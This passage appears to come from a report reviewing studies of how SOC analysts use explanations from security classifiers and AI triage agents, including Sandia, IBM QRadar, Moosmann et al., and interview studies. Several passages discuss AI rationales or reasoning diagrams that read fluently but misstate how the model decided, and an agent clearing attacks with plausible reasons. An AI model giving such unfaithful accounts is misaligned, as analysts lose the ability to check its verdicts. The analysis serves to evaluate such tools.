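The researchers then interviewed three people who helped maintain the classifier. Maintainers had more use for explanations because their job includes finding wrong labels and choosing files to add to the training data. All three said the tool should also show how confident the classifier was. Another complaint was that the ten features on the chart made up only a small part of the total score, so a reader couldn't tell how close the file was to getting the opposite label.

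The interviews also suggest how errors could persist. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the classifier's, but the analysts usually agreed with the classifier. If the maintainer takes this agreement as confirmation of a label, a mistake that both the classifier and the analyst made could enter the training data as a correct example.

### IBM's knowledge graph

Analysts may also struggle with a display that impresses buyers. *Bringing the Security Analyst into the Loop* (Rogers, 2019), written by a design researcher at IBM, describes how this happened with QRadar Advisor with Watson, an IBM product that helps analysts investigate alerts.

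The product gathered records from the customer's network and matched them with threat reports that a language-processing model had extracted from the web. It displayed the result as a knowledge graph. Each node represented an entity, such as a computer, a user, an internet address or a piece of malware, and each line represented a relationship between two entities. The graph of a complex incident could have hundreds of nodes.

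In 2018, IBM researchers spent three days in the SOC of a company that provides security services to more than 500 customers, and one day in the SOC of a large distributor of manufactured components. They shadowed six analysts and met a security leader and his staff.

Security leaders admired the graph in demonstrations. One said it "looks like the Internet" and that senior managers would say "wow" if they saw it on a screen. Analysts with little experience of the product called it "this big spider web".

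Analysts asked whether a computer on their network had connected to a malicious address or a security device had blocked the attempt, whether anyone had run the malware, and which machines were involved. The graph didn't clearly distinguish blocked connections from completed ones, or show where the attack had entered the network.

One analyst told the researchers about 20 false alarms set off when staff in India shared a celebrity news story. The news site had the same IP address as a malicious site. A graph of this incident could correctly link the employees' computers to the address and the address to the malicious site, although nobody had visited that site.

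Some analysts had little reason to open the graph. One said there was no need to click "Investigate" if the product's summary paragraph listed no findings. Similarly, an analyst who reads on a triage card that an email is harmless may never open the reasoning trace.

IBM designed a replacement that groups related entities and arranges them in four lanes, leading from the source of the incident to the threat. It also marks which connections the security devices blocked. The team interviewed five analysts about several possible designs, then discussed the final one with eight analysts and leaders from five customers. This second group liked it, and the participants Rogers quotes found it cleaner and easier to follow. One goal was for a junior analyst to complete triage five times more efficiently, but Rogers gives no triage times or error rates. The paper predates the planned release in early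 2020, so it has no data on the design in use.

The case is good evidence that a buyer's admiration for a diagram is a poor guide to whether analysts can use it. It is less directly relevant to visual reasoning traces, because IBM's graph showed the incident rather than the product's reasoning. Designers can arrange facts about an incident in whatever order suits analysts without making them false, but they have less freedom with a reasoning trace. If an agent settled on "malicious" after opening an attachment and only then checked the sender, a diagram that runs from sender to attachment to verdict would be easy to follow but would misrepresent what the agent did.

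### How well analysts explain their own verdicts

A vendor might object that analysts don't explain their own decisions well either. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, searched 257 documents and found only one earlier study, by Kersten and colleagues, that examined this with SOC analysts. They then studied 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe in April 2025.

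They chose six cases from real alarms that the SOC had received several weeks earlier. The analysts worked alone with their usual tools, which did not include AI, and had 30 minutes for all six. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. Three researchers judged the explanations, mainly on whether they showed an understanding of the cause and would be useful to another analyst.

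| Case | Correct verdicts, out of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Traffic from developers' computers (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server (true alarm) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions over Wi-Fi (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script in quarantine (true alarm) | 10 | 4 |

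The analysts gave the correct verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). Moosmann and colleagues report that 39% of the explanations reflected the actual root cause. This figure matches 22 of the 57 explanations that accompanied a correct verdict, and those 22 make up 31% of all 72 decisions. The case-by-case results add up to 23 correct explanations instead of 22, which makes little difference. More seriously, the researchers list the Windows case as a false alarm but call it a true alarm in a footnote, so the scores for that case are doubtful.

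Eleven analysts recognized the developers' traffic as a false alarm, but only one correctly explained it, citing a firewall rule for developers. Some participants confirmed that they had relied on what felt normal. There were only two possible answers, so a few of the correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses.

Neither experience nor confidence was a reliable sign of a good explanation. Moosmann and colleagues attribute the success of three top performers to their method, which included comparing several log fields and looking up machines in the SOC's asset database. This is plausible, but two of the three gave only two correct explanations each, and another participant gave three.

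The study tested whether explanations were correct and useful, not whether they were faithful to how the analyst decided. One analyst justified the verdict on the malicious script by writing that the endpoint protection software had recognized it as malicious. The researchers rejected this answer because it would apply to any alert from that software. But it may be why the analyst called the alarm true. To find out, the researchers would have had to show the analyst the same case without the software's label.

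The 39% figure therefore can't serve as a human benchmark for faithfulness. It could be a rough benchmark for naming the right cause, but the analysts had only about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues suggest that some knew the reason but expressed it badly. To claim that its product explains alerts better than analysts do, a vendor would have to test it on the same cases under the same scoring rules.

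Bad explanations may also be easier to recognize when they come from people than from language models. One participant wrote "action was prevented, it is OK", from which a colleague can tell that the analyst had not looked much further. A language model's explanation can be fluent and specific even when it doesn't reflect how the model decided.

The results also raise doubts about how well analysts can check a product's reasons. Most of these analysts knew that the developers' traffic was harmless but couldn't explain why. If a triage card said the same traffic was harmless because it came from a routine software update, most of them would agree with the verdict but have no explanation of their own to compare with the card's. The wrong reason could easily end up in the case record. But a card that cited and linked to the firewall rule would give most of these analysts something they had missed.

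### What analysts say they want

Eriksson and Grov's *Towards XAI in the SOC* describes interviews from 2022 with ten people from one SOC. The participants saw two alerts about network scans. One came from a written rule that fires when an address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with one from LIME and with one from SHAP. Each explanation listed the three features with the highest scores.

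Participants thought that neither kind of alert was faster to analyze than the other, and that the neural network's alert took more knowledge and skill to interpret. One person said SHAP and LIME showed features "I never would have thought of checking", and expected to work faster by starting with the most important features.

An unfamiliar feature may not be useful. The SHAP list included a time-to-live of 254. Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that the sender's system sets and each router reduces by one. In a recorded dataset, its value could identify the machines that generated the attacks, much as the port numbers did in the CTU-13 recordings. Eriksson and Grov do not report checking whether it was such an artefact. If it was, an analyst who started with that feature on a real network would waste time.

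Many participants wanted to know more about the model than SHAP or LIME could show them. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details from analysts. Participants also thought an alert should include the past performance of the rule or model that raised it. This would help an analyst decide how much to trust the verdict, and the vendor could supply it without claiming to know what caused a particular verdict.

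In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) found that SOC professionals had less patience with technical detail. They surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24, including nine who did first-line triage. They recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, so the sample may not represent SOCs in general. Their main findings come from the interviews.

The interviewees wanted a short summary, the signs of an attack and the next steps. One said that an explanation of the algorithm "slows me down". They also wanted context, such as the log data or past incidents behind a 92% confidence score. Several treated charts and feature scores as secondary, but some were interested in timelines that connect related alerts into one account of an attack.

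The two sets of interviews may be compatible. Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees often described what they would look at first during triage, while Eriksson and Grov's discussed an unfamiliar kind of detector away from their alert queues. An analyst could reasonably want both a short card for each alert and a thorough briefing on the model.

A product could satisfy all of these wishes and still misstate why it reached a verdict. One narrative that Rastogi and colleagues offer as an example of a good explanation misdescribes even the evidence. The log shows one failed login, a user switching to the administrator account, and an outbound connection. The narrative describes these as "brute-force access" followed by possible data theft, although the log shows neither repeated attempts nor a successful login from the suspicious address. It also matches the sequence to an attack technique that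 uses the Windows command shell, but the commands in the log belong to Linux and similar systems. The narrative reads well, and a busy analyst might not notice these errors.

Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, and present this as a reason to build better explanations. But this willingness could be dangerous, since Bono's analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had cleared with a plausible reason.

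Their paper includes a "Trust-Explainability curve", on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. The researchers coded interview remarks for trust and complexity, scored trust from 1 to 5 and plotted the averages. The curve is a reasonable summary of how much detail people say they want, but it doesn't show whether an analyst at the peak would be right to trust the product.

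The paper also briefly describes a test in a simulated SOC. Analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or the researchers' design, which adjusts the level of detail to the analyst's role. Average time per alert was 3.3 minutes with the new design and 4.1 with the basic one. Trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with the new design and 64% with the basic one. Rastogi and colleagues do not state how many people took part. Matching the model's confidence is only desirable if that confidence is accurate.

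One of their interviewees suggested that an explainable dashboard could teach junior staff by "talking to [them] like another colleague". This is one person's opinion, but a study could test it by giving the explanations to some new analysts and not others for a few months, then having both groups triage new alerts with the product switched off. If the product stayed on, juniors who had only learned to accept its verdicts would seem to have learned to triage.

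Some participants in Moosmann and colleagues' study said they had learned from the exercise after the researchers gave them feedback on their results. Such feedback tells analysts where they went wrong, but a junior analyst who reads an AI's rationales doesn't know which are mistaken, and could learn the product's errors along with its sound reasoning.

### Why preference, use and accuracy can diverge

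It is easy to say in an interview that explanations are important, but opening one takes time that an analyst could spend on the next alert. The Sandia analysts seemed to trust the classifier and so thought errors unlikely, and the separate program made checking more work. They could have welcomed explanations in principle and still had good reason not to open them.

Low use limits how much an explanation can affect accuracy. Suppose reading it makes analysts 10 percentage points more accurate, a large effect. If they open it in 4 events out of 17, as the Sandia analysts did, average accuracy rises by only 2.4 points, or less than half of one decision over 17 events. An experiment that shows everyone the explanation would measure close to the full 10 points and overstate the benefit of installing the tool. It could also overstate the harm from misleading rationales for the same reason, although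 a wrong verdict can mislead even analysts who never read the rationale.

A SOC also cannot simply compare the cases in which analysts opened the explanation with the rest, because analysts may have opened it when the cases were hard. A higher error rate in those cases would then not show that the explanation had misled them. At Sandia, analysts opened the new tool in two events. One was the only event that the classifier had labeled uncertain, and the other took nearly a day to close. A SOC could avoid this problem by making the explanation available for a random half of its alerts, then comparing all the alerts in each half, whether or not anyone opened the explanation.

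People who do read explanations may still follow the verdict regardless. Before the pilot, Stites and other Sandia researchers tested explanations of a spam classifier on people who were mostly not security analysts. According to Nyre-Yu and colleagues, participants often agreed with the classifier whatever the explanation showed, and the number of features shown made no significant difference. If people agree with a classifier regardless of its explanations, high accuracy would not show that they learned anything from them.

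None of these field studies and interviews covered analysts working with an agent that displays its reasoning as a diagram. Microsoft's summary card avoids one of the Sandia tool's main obstacles because it appears in the incident the analyst already has open, but the full trace takes further clicks to reach. A SOC could use the Sandia researchers' logging method to find out how often analysts open the trace, and whether they do so before or after accepting the verdict.
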